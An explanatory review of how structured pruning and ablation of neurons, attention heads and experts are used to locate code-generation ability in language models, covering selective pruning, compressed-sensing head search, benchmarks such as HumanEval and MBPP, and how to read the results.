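# Locating domain-specific abilities in language models by structured pruning, with code generation as the main case

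## What does removing parts of a language model tell us about where an ability lies?

Structured pruning means removing whole parts, such as neurons, attention heads or layers, from a trained neural network. Engineers use it mainly to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. Researchers also use it to study large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They remove parts of a model and infer what those parts did from how its performance changes. If a model can no longer write programs but handles ordinary prose and general questions about as well as before, the removed parts are candidates for where its coding ability lies. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) chose coding for such experiments because it is a common and powerful skill with excellent datasets, and because removing it in a laboratory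 carries little risk.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that suits pruning. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and all layers pass information to one another through it.

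Each layer has two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel. A head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to it at another, which is how information moves between tokens. In a program, a head might carry the type of a variable from the line that defines it to the line that uses it. The second, the feed-forward block, works on each token separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

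Heads and neurons only add to the residual stream, so deleting one removes a single term from a sum. The other heads and neurons in the same block compute exactly what they did before. But later blocks receive a changed sum, so their outputs change too, and the effect of removing one head can spread through the rest of the model.

Many recent models replace the single feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, which is a pool of parallel feed-forward networks (the experts) and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two open models in Jha's *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. The router sends each token through eight of them, and one further expert processes every token. Deleting a neuron leaves a gap, but when an expert is deleted, the router still picks eight from those that remain, so a token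 that would have gone to the deleted expert goes to the next-ranked one.

### Removing weights and removing units

All these parts are stored as rows and columns in weight matrices. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights and leaves zeros scattered through the matrix, while structured pruning removes whole parts and leaves a smaller, dense matrix (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*).

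A toy feed-forward block has four neurons and a three-dimensional residual stream. Each row of its output matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the stream. Both methods in the table remove three of the matrix's twelve weights. Unstructured pruning here removes the three weights closest to zero, and structured pruning removes the neuron with the smallest row.

| Neuron | Before pruning | After unstructured pruning | After structured pruning |
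|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, −0.10, 0.40 | 0.90, 0, 0.40 | 0.90, −0.10, 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.70, −0.30 | 0, 0.70, −0.30 | 0.05, 0.70, −0.30 |
| 3 | −0.20, 0.30, 0.25 | −0.20, 0.30, 0.25 | (gone) |
| 4 | 0.50, −0.80, 0.02 | 0.50, −0.80, 0 | 0.50, −0.80, 0.02 |

After unstructured pruning, all four neurons still work, though three are slightly altered. After structured pruning, neuron 3 is missing and the others are unchanged, so any change in the model's behaviour comes from removing that neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots give a similar reason for pruning neurons instead of weights. They wanted to separate abilities from one another, not to make the network sparser.

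Permanently deleting a neuron also means deleting the weights that feed it. Deleting an attention head means deleting the matrices that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them, along with its block of the output matrix. To measure a unit's effect, researchers only need to set its output to zero, which they call ablation. The model then behaves as if the unit's weights were gone.

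The toy matrix also shows that the importance of a unit depends on what else is missing. Suppose neurons 2 and 4 both have activation 1. Losing neuron 2 alone produces a squared error of 0.58 in the block's output, and losing neuron 4 alone an error of 0.89. Losing both produces an error of only 0.39, because their middle weights, 0.70 and −0.80, nearly cancel. Xu and colleagues give the general formula. If $w_i$ is the row of neuron $i$ and $y_i$ its activation, the expected error from removing neurons $i$ and $j$ together is

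$$Q_{ii} + Q_{jj} + 2Q_{ij}, \qquad Q_{ij} = (w_i \cdot w_j)\,\mathbb{E}[y_i y_j].$$

Most structured pruning methods score each unit in isolation, which amounts to leaving out the last term.

### Pruning to shrink a model and pruning to find an ability

Early work on transformers found that many attention heads could be removed with little effect. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took an English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer and ablated one head at a time. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, only eight changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved. They then removed heads cumulatively from the whole network, starting with those whose removal they estimated, using gradients,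 would change the model's error least. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable harm. BERT, an early language model that they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, could lose 40%. Past those points performance dropped sharply. A head that can be removed alone without harm may therefore still do useful work, which other heads can take over until they are removed too.

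In the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model. This lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 0.15 points. They put a gate on each head and continued training the encoder with a penalty for every open gate, which closed the gates of the less useful heads. The last heads to be removed had specialized functions, with some attending to the neighbouring word and others linking a verb to its subject or object.

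Because the encoder kept learning during pruning, some of these functions moved. In the most heavily pruned models, heads that had followed neighbouring words began to track syntax too. This is harmless if the aim is a small translation model, but it makes any conclusion about where a function was in the original model less certain. The later experiments on coding by Pochinkov and Schoots, and by Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, leave the remaining weights unchanged.

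Compression and localisation both rank a model's units by importance, but compression removes the least important ones. To locate coding, researchers instead remove the units most important for coding, preferably ones that matter little for other text, and measure the damage. Pochinkov and Schoots do this with individual neurons. Bair and colleagues also distinguish their work from unlearning, which aims to remove some knowledge from a model reliably. They damage the model only to find out which heads a task depends on.

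### Reading the damage

A localisation experiment needs at least four scores.

| | Intact model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | a | b |
| Other text | c | d |

Suppose removing part of a model lowers its score on code from a to b and its score on other text from c to d. Selectivity is the difference between the two drops, (a − b) − (c − d). A domain-specific unit is suggested when b is far below a and d is close to c.

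A drop in coding scores after a unit is removed is weak evidence that the unit is specific to coding, because a model needs some of its units for nearly everything. Bair and colleagues found several such attention heads, which they call universal. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, ablating one head in an early layer lowered the average score on two coding benchmarks by 63.4 percentage points. The head was not specific to coding, since scores also fell by 81.3 points on mathematics and 37.9 points on a set of general benchmarks. Given a range of programming problems, the ablated model answered every one with the same function for testing whether a number is prime.

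This head is also a reason for caution about the bottom row. Its selectivity is 25.5 points against the general benchmarks but −17.9 against mathematics. Selectivity depends on which other text the experimenter chooses, so a single comparison set is weak evidence.

Removing any other set of units of the same size might also have produced the same four scores. A working program requires dozens of correct tokens in a row, while a multiple-choice answer requires one, so general damage might well lower code scores first. Repeating the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen units would test this. If random removal produces the same gap between code and other text, the original result is no evidence that the selection method found units specific to code.

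Jha shows how much such a control can matter, in an experiment that keeps the coding-relevant units instead of removing them. Jha deleted half the experts in every layer of the Qwen model, keeping those that contributed most on a code-heavy sample of text. The pruned model solved 89.6% of a set of Python problems, against 89.0% for the intact model. With a random half of the experts kept instead, it solved 31.1%. Without that last figure, a reader could conclude that the model has enough spare capacity to perform as well with any half of its experts.

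Removing a set of units tests whether they are necessary for coding, while keeping them and removing most of the rest tests whether they are sufficient. Jha's experiment tests sufficiency only in a qualified sense, because the pruned model keeps all its attention layers and the expert that every token passes through. Neither property implies the other. Bair and colleagues describe their task-specific heads as "necessary, but not sufficient" because the models performed poorly in preliminary experiments that kept those heads and ablated most of the rest. Conversely, a set of units can be sufficient without being necessary if other units can take over. Showing that a unit is necessary also doesn't settle whether the ability is located there, since a lamp needs its fuse to light but the fuse doesn't produce the light.

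### How the experiments score code

The cheapest measures need only a sample of existing text. Next-token accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy, is the share of positions at which the model's likeliest token is the one that actually comes next. Perplexity also takes account of how much probability the model gave to the right token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

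Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Both measures apply to any text, so they make it easy to compare code with prose, but they can miss the loss of an ability. Jha's Qwen model with a random half of its experts had a perplexity of 4.82 on unseen code, better than the intact model's 5.38, yet its solve rate on problems was 58 percentage points lower. In a perplexity test, the model always predicts from correct text, so a mistake at one token doesn't affect the next prediction. When it writes a program, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and this model started repeating itself.

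A more demanding test is to run the code the model writes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval for this purpose. It has 164 Python problems, each with the opening line of a function, a description of what the function should do, and a set of tests (7.7 on average). The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the public code that models train on already contains solutions to many existing problems. They judged programs by tests rather than by similarity to a reference solution, since two correct programs can look entirely different. BLEU scores, which measure that similarity, overlapped considerably between the correct and incorrect programs in their data.

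Their score, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes all tests. To estimate it with less noise, they generate $n$ programs per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and average over problems the quantity

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that k programs drawn from the n include at least one that works. With 3 working programs out of 10, a problem contributes 0.30 to pass@1 and about 0.92 to pass@5. Pruning studies often have the model write a single program by always taking the likeliest token, and pass@1 is then just the share of problems solved.

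The other common benchmark is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). It contains 974 short, beginner-level Python tasks. Each has a description, usually one sentence long, and three tests. The median solution is five lines long.

With so few tests, faulty programs can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but still passed every HumanEval test. The paper's extended version of HumanEval, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests and lowered the pass@k of the models examined by up to 28.9%. MBPP+ extends MBPP in the same way. Jha's percentages above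 come from HumanEval+.

These benchmarks limit what a pruning experiment can show in two ways. First, they can detect a loss of programming ability only if the model could solve some of the problems before pruning. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems when Chen and colleagues tested it, and for weak models, next-token accuracy and perplexity may be the only usable measures. Second, the benchmarks are small. One problem out of 164 is worth 0.6 percentage points, and Jha estimates that a comparison between two models on HumanEval+ is uncertain by about three to four points either way, so a fall of two points after pruning could easily be chance.

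## How is coding ability removed neuron by neuron, and how cleanly does it come out?

Selective pruning deletes the neurons that a language model uses more for one kind of text than for another. Pochinkov and Schoots presented it in *Dissecting Large Language Models* at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, and their fuller 2024 paper reports the experiments on code. The method involves no training. It uses two samples of text: a forget set, which illustrates the ability to be removed, and a retain set, which illustrates what should be kept. In the main experiment, the forget set was program code and the retain set was general text.

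### From activations to a ranking

The first step is to run both samples through the model and record how active each neuron is. Pochinkov and Schoots used samples of 100,000 next-token predictions, after trying sizes from a thousand to a million. Larger samples made the pruning more targeted but proportionally slower.

For most tokens, most feed-forward neurons have activations at or near zero and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as a neuron's default value and measure its importance for a text by how far it departs from that value. They tried four measures. For a neuron with activations $z_1, \dots, z_N$ over the $N$ tokens of a dataset, and mean activation $\bar z$, these are

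$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{i : z_i > 0\}}{N}, \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |z_i|,$$

$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^2}, \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}.$$

Two hypothetical neurons show how the measures differ. Over four tokens, one has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the other has an activation of 0.5 on each token.

| Measure | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
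|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 0 |

Scoring by frequency ranks the always-on neuron higher, while scoring by root mean square ranks the neuron with a rare, strong response higher. The always-on neuron has a standard deviation of zero because its value never changes, so its activation carries no information about the text. Deleting it could still do harm, because that would remove a fixed vector from every token.

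Mean absolute activation was the most reliable measure across the parts of the models, and the main results use it. The choice of measure hardly mattered for OPT's feed-forward neurons but mattered a good deal for Galactica's. Pochinkov and Schoots take this as a hint that better measures exist. If so, their results understate how far the two abilities can be separated.

Each neuron then gets a score, its importance on the forget set divided by its importance on the retain set:

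$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Three more invented neurons show what the ratio does when $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

| Neuron | Mean absolute activation on code | On general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

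Neuron B is the most active on code, but it stays because general text activates it almost as strongly. Without the ratio, pruning would start with the units that the model needs for everything. But the ratio also means that C is removed first, even though its activation on code is a thirtieth of A's. Deleting C will barely change the model unless C's output vector is very long.

The score therefore ranks neurons by how specific they are to code, not by how much the model's coding depends on them. Including the length of the output vector wouldn't change this, since the length would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 does help, because it lowers C's score from 20 to 1.8 but A's only from 12 to 10, so A is removed first.

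### Deleting, recomputing and deleting again

Pochinkov and Schoots delete a feed-forward neuron by setting to zero its bias and the input and output weights that connect it to the residual stream.

Attention heads have no neurons in the usual sense. A head in OPT-1.3B maps each token's vector to a shorter vector of 64 numbers, called its value. It then takes a weighted average of the values of the tokens it attends to and maps that average back into the residual stream. Pochinkov and Schoots call each of the 64 numbers in the average an attention neuron. To delete one, they zero the row of the value matrix and the bias entry that produce it, along with the column of the output matrix that maps it back into the residual stream. They don't change the weights that determine where the head attends.

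They also don't edit the model's vocabulary matrices, which translate tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end. Editing those could amount to blacklisting particular words, which would damage other text that uses them.

In each round they delete 2% of the original neurons, choosing those with the highest scores. They then measure accuracy on both kinds of text and run the samples through the pruned model to recompute all the scores. After 50 rounds no neurons of the chosen kind remain. OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model in the study, has about 524,000 feed-forward neurons, so each round removes about 10,500. All the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

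Recomputing the scores is meant to identify neurons that take over the function of deleted ones, but the gain was modest. On OPT-1.3B, deleting the same number of neurons all at once, by their scores in the intact model, at first worked as well as recomputing or slightly better. It failed only late in the process, when accuracy on code began to rise again as more neurons were deleted.

A deleted neuron's activation can also be replaced with a value other than zero. If a neuron's activation is normally 0.5, setting it to zero gives later layers inputs that were rare in training. To correct for this, Pochinkov and Schoots tried adding each deleted neuron's average contribution on the retain set back into the output. This did not work well in early tests on attention neurons, and they kept using zeros.

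### Code against general text

The experiments covered four families of models: OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words instead of continuing a text. The models ranged from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The general text came from the Pile, EleutherAI's large mixed collection. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out everything labeled as coming from GitHub. Their code sample was a separate collection of GitHub files in many programming languages. Some code probably remained in the general text, and they expected a stricter filter to improve the separation slightly.

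Pruning OPT-6.7B until its next-token accuracy on code fell by about 80%, relative to the intact model, also lowered its accuracy on general text from the Pile by 20%. At an earlier stage of pruning, accuracy had fallen by about 35% on code and 5% on the Pile. The smaller OPT-1.3B, when intact, predicts 70.5% of code tokens and 51.3% of Pile tokens correctly. If OPT-6.7B starts from similar levels, the heavier pruning leaves it with an accuracy of about 14% on code and 41% on the Pile.

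Pruning becomes less selective as it goes on. By the time general accuracy has fallen 5%, accuracy on code has fallen 35%, seven times as much. The next 15% drop in general accuracy comes with a further 45% drop on code, only three times as much. Accuracy on code also declined fairly smoothly as more neurons were deleted, which fits a population of neurons that ranges gradually from mostly code to mostly general, with many in between. Deleting a compact coding module would probably have made accuracy on code collapse suddenly, with little effect on other text.

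The gap looks wider when measured by perplexity. In the same model, perplexity rose 64-fold on code and twofold on the Pile. Perplexity is exponential in the loss, so it is fairer to compare logarithms, which show that the model's loss rose by six bits per token on code and one bit on general text. OPT-1.3B's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 6.5 on code and 12.5 on the Pile, and the same multiples would raise these to about 420 and 25.

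The pruning that raised perplexity on code 64-fold also doubled general perplexity. In another experiment in the same paper, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned GPT-2 Large to remove toxic comments and stopped once perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 18.0 to 18.5. By that standard, the model pruned for code is badly damaged in general, though its coding is damaged far more.

When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the experiment, making general text the forget set and code the retain set, accuracy fell further on general text than on code. If code were simply more fragile, its accuracy would have fallen further both times. This suggests that the activation scores reflect a real difference between neurons, at least in these models. Pruning separated Python from code in general less well than it separated code from the Pile, and the separation was worse in smaller models than in larger ones.

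What the deleted neurons contributed is less clear, because the score was next-token accuracy and nobody ran any programs written by the pruned models. Much of source code is easy to predict. The most common tokens in the Python sample were spaces, line breaks, full stops and brackets. To check whether such tokens explained the result, Pochinkov and Schoots left out the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten. The pruning then appeared slightly more selective, so the effect is not confined to punctuation.

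OPT is also an odd model for studying coding ability. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, list the parts of the Pile used to train it, and GitHub is not among them. The training data probably included some code from web pages and forum posts, but not in bulk. The 1.3B version still predicts 70% of code tokens, which shows how well a model can do on this test using general patterns, such as repeating a name that appeared a few lines earlier. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle text in the format of code.

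### Reducing a pruning curve to one number

Fifty rounds of pruning give fifty pairs of accuracies, one for code and one for general text, which form a curve from the intact model to the fully pruned one. To compare methods or models, Pochinkov and Schoots reduce each curve to a single figure, the largest gap in any round between the drop in code accuracy and the drop in general-text accuracy. For OPT-6.7B, the point where code accuracy has dropped 80% and general-text accuracy 20% gives a gap of 60 percentage points.

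Early experiments with selective pruning used the area under the curve instead. Let the horizontal axis be the share of its original accuracy that the model keeps on general text, and the vertical axis the share it keeps on code. The intact model is at the top right corner, (1, 1), and a model that has lost everything is at (0, 0). If pruning removed all of coding before it touched anything else, the curve would go straight down and then left, with an area of 0 beneath it. If the two abilities declined in step, the curve would be the diagonal, with an area of ½. In the reverse experiment, a perfect separation goes left first and then down, with an area of 1. For a curve with area $A$, the separability percentage is

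$$100 \times |1 - 2A|,$$

which is 0 for the diagonal and 100 for a perfect separation in either direction.

Connecting the intact model, the two known points (0.95, 0.65) and (0.80, 0.20), and the origin with straight lines gives a rough estimate of separability for OPT-6.7B. The three strips under the lines have areas of 0.041, 0.064 and 0.080. Their total of 0.185 gives a separability of 63%.

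The last strip supplies over two fifths of the area, even though the model has already lost more than a fifth of its general accuracy by then. This is a flaw in the measure, because the behavior of a badly damaged model is weak evidence of where coding was in the intact one, yet it counts as much as the early rounds. The straight line in that strip is also a guess, since pruning all feed-forward neurons might not bring accuracy to exactly zero.

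The diagonal is also a doubtful zero point, because random deletion may hurt code more than prose. The curve for random deletion would be a better baseline. Accuracy also sometimes rises after a further round of pruning, which makes the curve double back on itself. Any such figure depends on the pruning method as much as on the model. A low percentage may mean that the abilities share neurons, or only that the scores didn't identify the separate ones.

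The largest gap shares this last weakness and has others. It is the best of 50 results, so chance can inflate it. It also favors heavy pruning. When OPT-6.7B has lost 35% on code and 5% on general text, the gap is only 30, half of what it reaches with further pruning, but this earlier result is arguably better evidence about specific neurons. The best value that random deletion reached also differed between the forward and reverse experiments, and in the reverse experiment some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random.

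### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and whole heads

Pochinkov and Schoots compared deleting only feed-forward neurons with deleting only attention neurons, using the largest gap as the measure. They used code as the forget set and the Pile as the retain set. The figures appear to be relative percentages, since they match the relative falls in the curves.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
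|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Deleting feed-forward neurons is more selective than deleting attention neurons in three of the four models, and twice as selective in OPT. In Pythia, the two are equally selective. Deleting both kinds together in OPT-1.3B worked slightly less well than deleting feed-forward neurons alone.

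One possible reason is that feed-forward neurons are more natural units than attention neurons. Each feed-forward neuron has its own activation function, a nonlinear step that applies to that neuron alone. An attention head has no such step between its value and output matrices, so one could rotate its 64 coordinates into any other set of axes and adjust both matrices to match without changing what the model computes. Something specific to code might therefore lie along a direction that no single attention neuron corresponds to. Pochinkov and Schoots tested one alternative set of axes, obtained by singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions of a matrix. As expected, accuracy before pruning stayed the same. Selectivity did not improve and may have become slightly worse, but this result does not rule out other sets of axes.

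Removing whole attention heads worked much less well than removing individual neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots scored each head by the mean or median importance of its neurons. The figures here, unlike those in the table, were measured after 20 rounds and with the top-ten accuracy that ignores common tokens, so they can safely be compared only with each other. In Pythia-1.4B the largest gap was 18.9 for heads, against 37.4 for attention neurons and 38.7 for feed-forward neurons. In OPT-1.3B it was 15.1 for heads, against 37.6 and 65.6. The paper also gives 15.1 and 65.6 for Galactica, which may be a copying error.

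The poor result of 2024 may be due more to how heads were chosen than to heads being general-purpose. Averaging over a head's 64 coordinates can hide a few that are highly specific. The average also reflects how active a head is, but removing the head may matter for other reasons. Bair and colleagues instead chose heads by how much damage removing them causes, and found that disabling five of more than a thousand can make a model's mathematical ability collapse while its general knowledge survives.

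### Did dropout make the neurons more specialised?

Pythia is the exception in the table, and it is also the only one of the four families trained without dropout. Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so that the network learns to work with parts missing. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate, because a network trained this way may store the same information in several places. When they found the opposite, they suggested that dropout makes individual neurons more task-specific. This would also explain the strong results for feed-forward neurons in OPT and Galactica, which, as they describe it, had dropout in their feed-forward layers. They proposed adding dropout to attention neurons during training, in the hope of making those separable too.

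The comparison behind this idea involves four families that differ in much else.

| | OPT | Galactica | RoBERTa | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| Activation function | ReLU | GeLU | GeLU | GeLU |
| Biases | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Training task | next token | next token | masked tokens | next token |
| Training text | web, books, news, forums | mostly scientific papers | mostly books, stories and news | the Pile, with GitHub |

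The amount of code in the training data, shown in the last row, could also explain the difference. Pythia's training data had the most code, about a tenth of the total, compared with 6.9% for *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) and little for OPT and RoBERTa. A model that has read a great deal of code alongside discussion of it might well process the two with more of the same neurons. The amount of code sorts the families just as well as dropout does, since Pythia has the most code and is the least separable. But because Pythia is the only family on its side of the comparison, almost any peculiarity of it would fit the result.

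The second part of the argument, which compares feed-forward and attention neurons within one model, wrongly assumes that only one of the two kinds was trained with dropout. Zhang and colleagues used dropout throughout OPT except in the embeddings, and Taylor and colleagues also applied it to attention in Galactica. The argument could still work if dropout acted on individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks but not in attention. Dropout in attention usually cuts links between tokens and leaves the individual coordinates of a head alone. But it is unclear from "throughout" whether dropout in OPT's feed-forward blocks acted on the neurons themselves or only on the block's output.

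Answering the question requires a pair of models that differ only in dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots trained no such pair, but Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) did, for a different purpose, in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia from scratch with and without dropout, and the versions without it were better language models. They then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, an editing technique that turns gradients into weight changes, succeeded slightly more often in the model without dropout. ReFT, which edits the model's internal representations, worked equally well in both.

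Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout leads a model to keep several independent copies of a fact, which makes its knowledge less localised and would explain the MEND result. This is close to what Pochinkov and Schoots had expected before they saw their own results, and it counts against the dropout hypothesis. But the evidence is weak, because the difference was small and appeared with only one of two techniques. Facts in BERT are also very different from coding in OPT, and how easily a fact can be edited is only an indirect sign of where it is stored. Liu and colleagues released their trained models, so someone could test the hypothesis more directly by running selective pruning on Pythia models that differ only in dropout. For now, the hypothesis rests on a correlation across four model families.

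### What happened on newer models

These experiments used OPT and Galactica, from 2022, and RoBERTa, from 2019, which are all small and weak compared with current models. Pochinkov and Schoots found the first sign that the method would not carry over easily to newer models when they used it to remove toxic comments from Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. The first step deleted 0.5% of feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second step of the same size, accuracy was 0% and perplexity exceeded 100,000.

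Pruning attention neurons alone caused no such collapse. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the collapse comes from pruning a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward blocks, whose very large activations interact with layer normalisation, the step that rescales a token's vector before each block processes it. The ratio score gives such neurons little protection because it ignores the absolute size of activations, which is also why it ranks neuron C first for pruning. For example, a neuron with a mean absolute activation of 90 on the forget set and 30 on the retain set scores 3. It would be pruned before a faint neuron with activations of 0.03 and 0.02, even if general text depends on it heavily.

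*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested selective pruning on four newer models: Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. The models wrote Python programs for the MBPP benchmark and solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. This was harder than the original task because the models had to produce working answers and because the retain set was mathematics, which is closer to code than most of the Pile is.

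Removing mathematics while keeping code worked, but trying to remove code while keeping mathematics made the models produce nonsense, even when they lost only 0.01% of their neurons, or about 50 in a model with half a million.

Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that coding and mathematics share neurons. In Gemma-2B, they show that two neurons that respond strongly to programming keywords and operators also respond to numbers. But sharing alone does not easily explain this collapse, because a neuron that both tasks use equally has a score near 1 and should be kept. Since deleting fifty neurons reduces a model to gibberish, it seems more likely that they include critical neurons like those in Llama 2, which may happen to be more active on code than on mathematics. The narrow retain set would make this more likely, because a neuron that matters for ordinary prose but not for school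 mathematics can still score high. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with general text as the retain set, so the original experiment might still succeed on these models.

Their own two methods do not delete neurons. Neuron Adjust shifts a neuron's value when that value is more typical of the skill to forget than of the skill to keep. Key Space Detection records the range of activations for every neuron in a layer on, say, coding problems. If a new prompt's activations fall within that range on every neuron, it stops the model and returns an error message. For most of the skills they tested, this cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%.

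The detector works far better than selective pruning as an unlearning method, but it provides a different kind of evidence about location because it leaves the coding ability intact and only blocks access to it. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues found a range that contained all the mathematics problems and none of the coding ones. The two skills therefore produce distinct patterns across a layer, even where single neurons take part in both.

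*SIMU* (2025) also scores feed-forward neurons, but it uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects the model's error on the forget set, whereas selective pruning measures only how active each neuron is. *SIMU* then retrains the high-scoring neurons instead of deleting them. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) extended the study of specialised neurons to Mistral 7B and a wider range of subjects. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) ablates abilities through low-rank edits rather than neuron by neuron. These edits change a weight matrix along a few directions that can involve many neurons.

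The dropout proposal suggested that training could make abilities easier to separate. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) pursue this more directly in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They assign chosen kinds of knowledge to dedicated modules during training, so they know where each kind should be and can later switch off its module.

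## Can a few attention heads be necessary for writing code?

Bair and colleagues remove a few whole attention heads, chosen by how far the model's scores fall without them, whereas selective pruning deletes thousands of neurons, chosen by how active they are. In each of six models from the Llama and Qwen families, Bair and colleagues found five heads whose removal hurts programming much more than general question answering. The effect varies widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B loses a fifth of its programming score, while Qwen-2.5-7B loses nearly all of it.

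### Finding five heads among a thousand

The most direct method is a greedy search, which ablates each head in turn, leaves off the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats with the remaining heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding five takes about 5,120 evaluations, and in each one the model writes programs for a whole set of problems. A one-shot greedy search stops after the first 1,024 evaluations and selects the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage.

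Bair and colleagues use an approach that takes less computation, borrowed from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero. They ablate random subsets of heads, measure accuracy after each ablation, and calculate which heads best explain the drops. The calculation assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for any one task, and additivity, meaning that removing several heads at once lowers accuracy by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

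A model with six heads is enough to show how this works. Suppose four evaluations give these results:

| Heads ablated | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 30 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 0 |

If the effects are additive, each fall in accuracy is the sum of three unknown effects. With four equations and six unknowns, infinitely many solutions fit. For example, removing head 2 could lower accuracy by 20 points and removing head 5 could lower it by 10, with the other heads having no effect. Or removing head 2 could lower accuracy by 30 points and removing head 6 could lower it by 10, while removing head 1 raises it by 10. Compressed sensing picks the solution with the smallest total effect, counting rises and falls in accuracy alike. The first solution has a total of 30 points and the second has a total of 50, so it prefers the first.

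No other solution has a total absolute effect as low as 30. Each head appears in two of the four subsets, so the six effects must add up to half of 60, and their absolute values can add up to 30 only if no head's removal helps. Heads 1, 4 and 6 must then each have an effect of zero, because removing them together caused no loss. The other three equations give 20 for head 2, 10 for head 5 and zero for head 3. This answer assumes sparsity and could still be wrong, since removing some heads can help. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) found such heads for MBPP and other tasks.

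For a real model with $N$ heads and $M$ evaluations, let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if evaluation $i$ ablates head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the accuracy in that evaluation. A standard regression method, the Lasso, then finds

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1.$$

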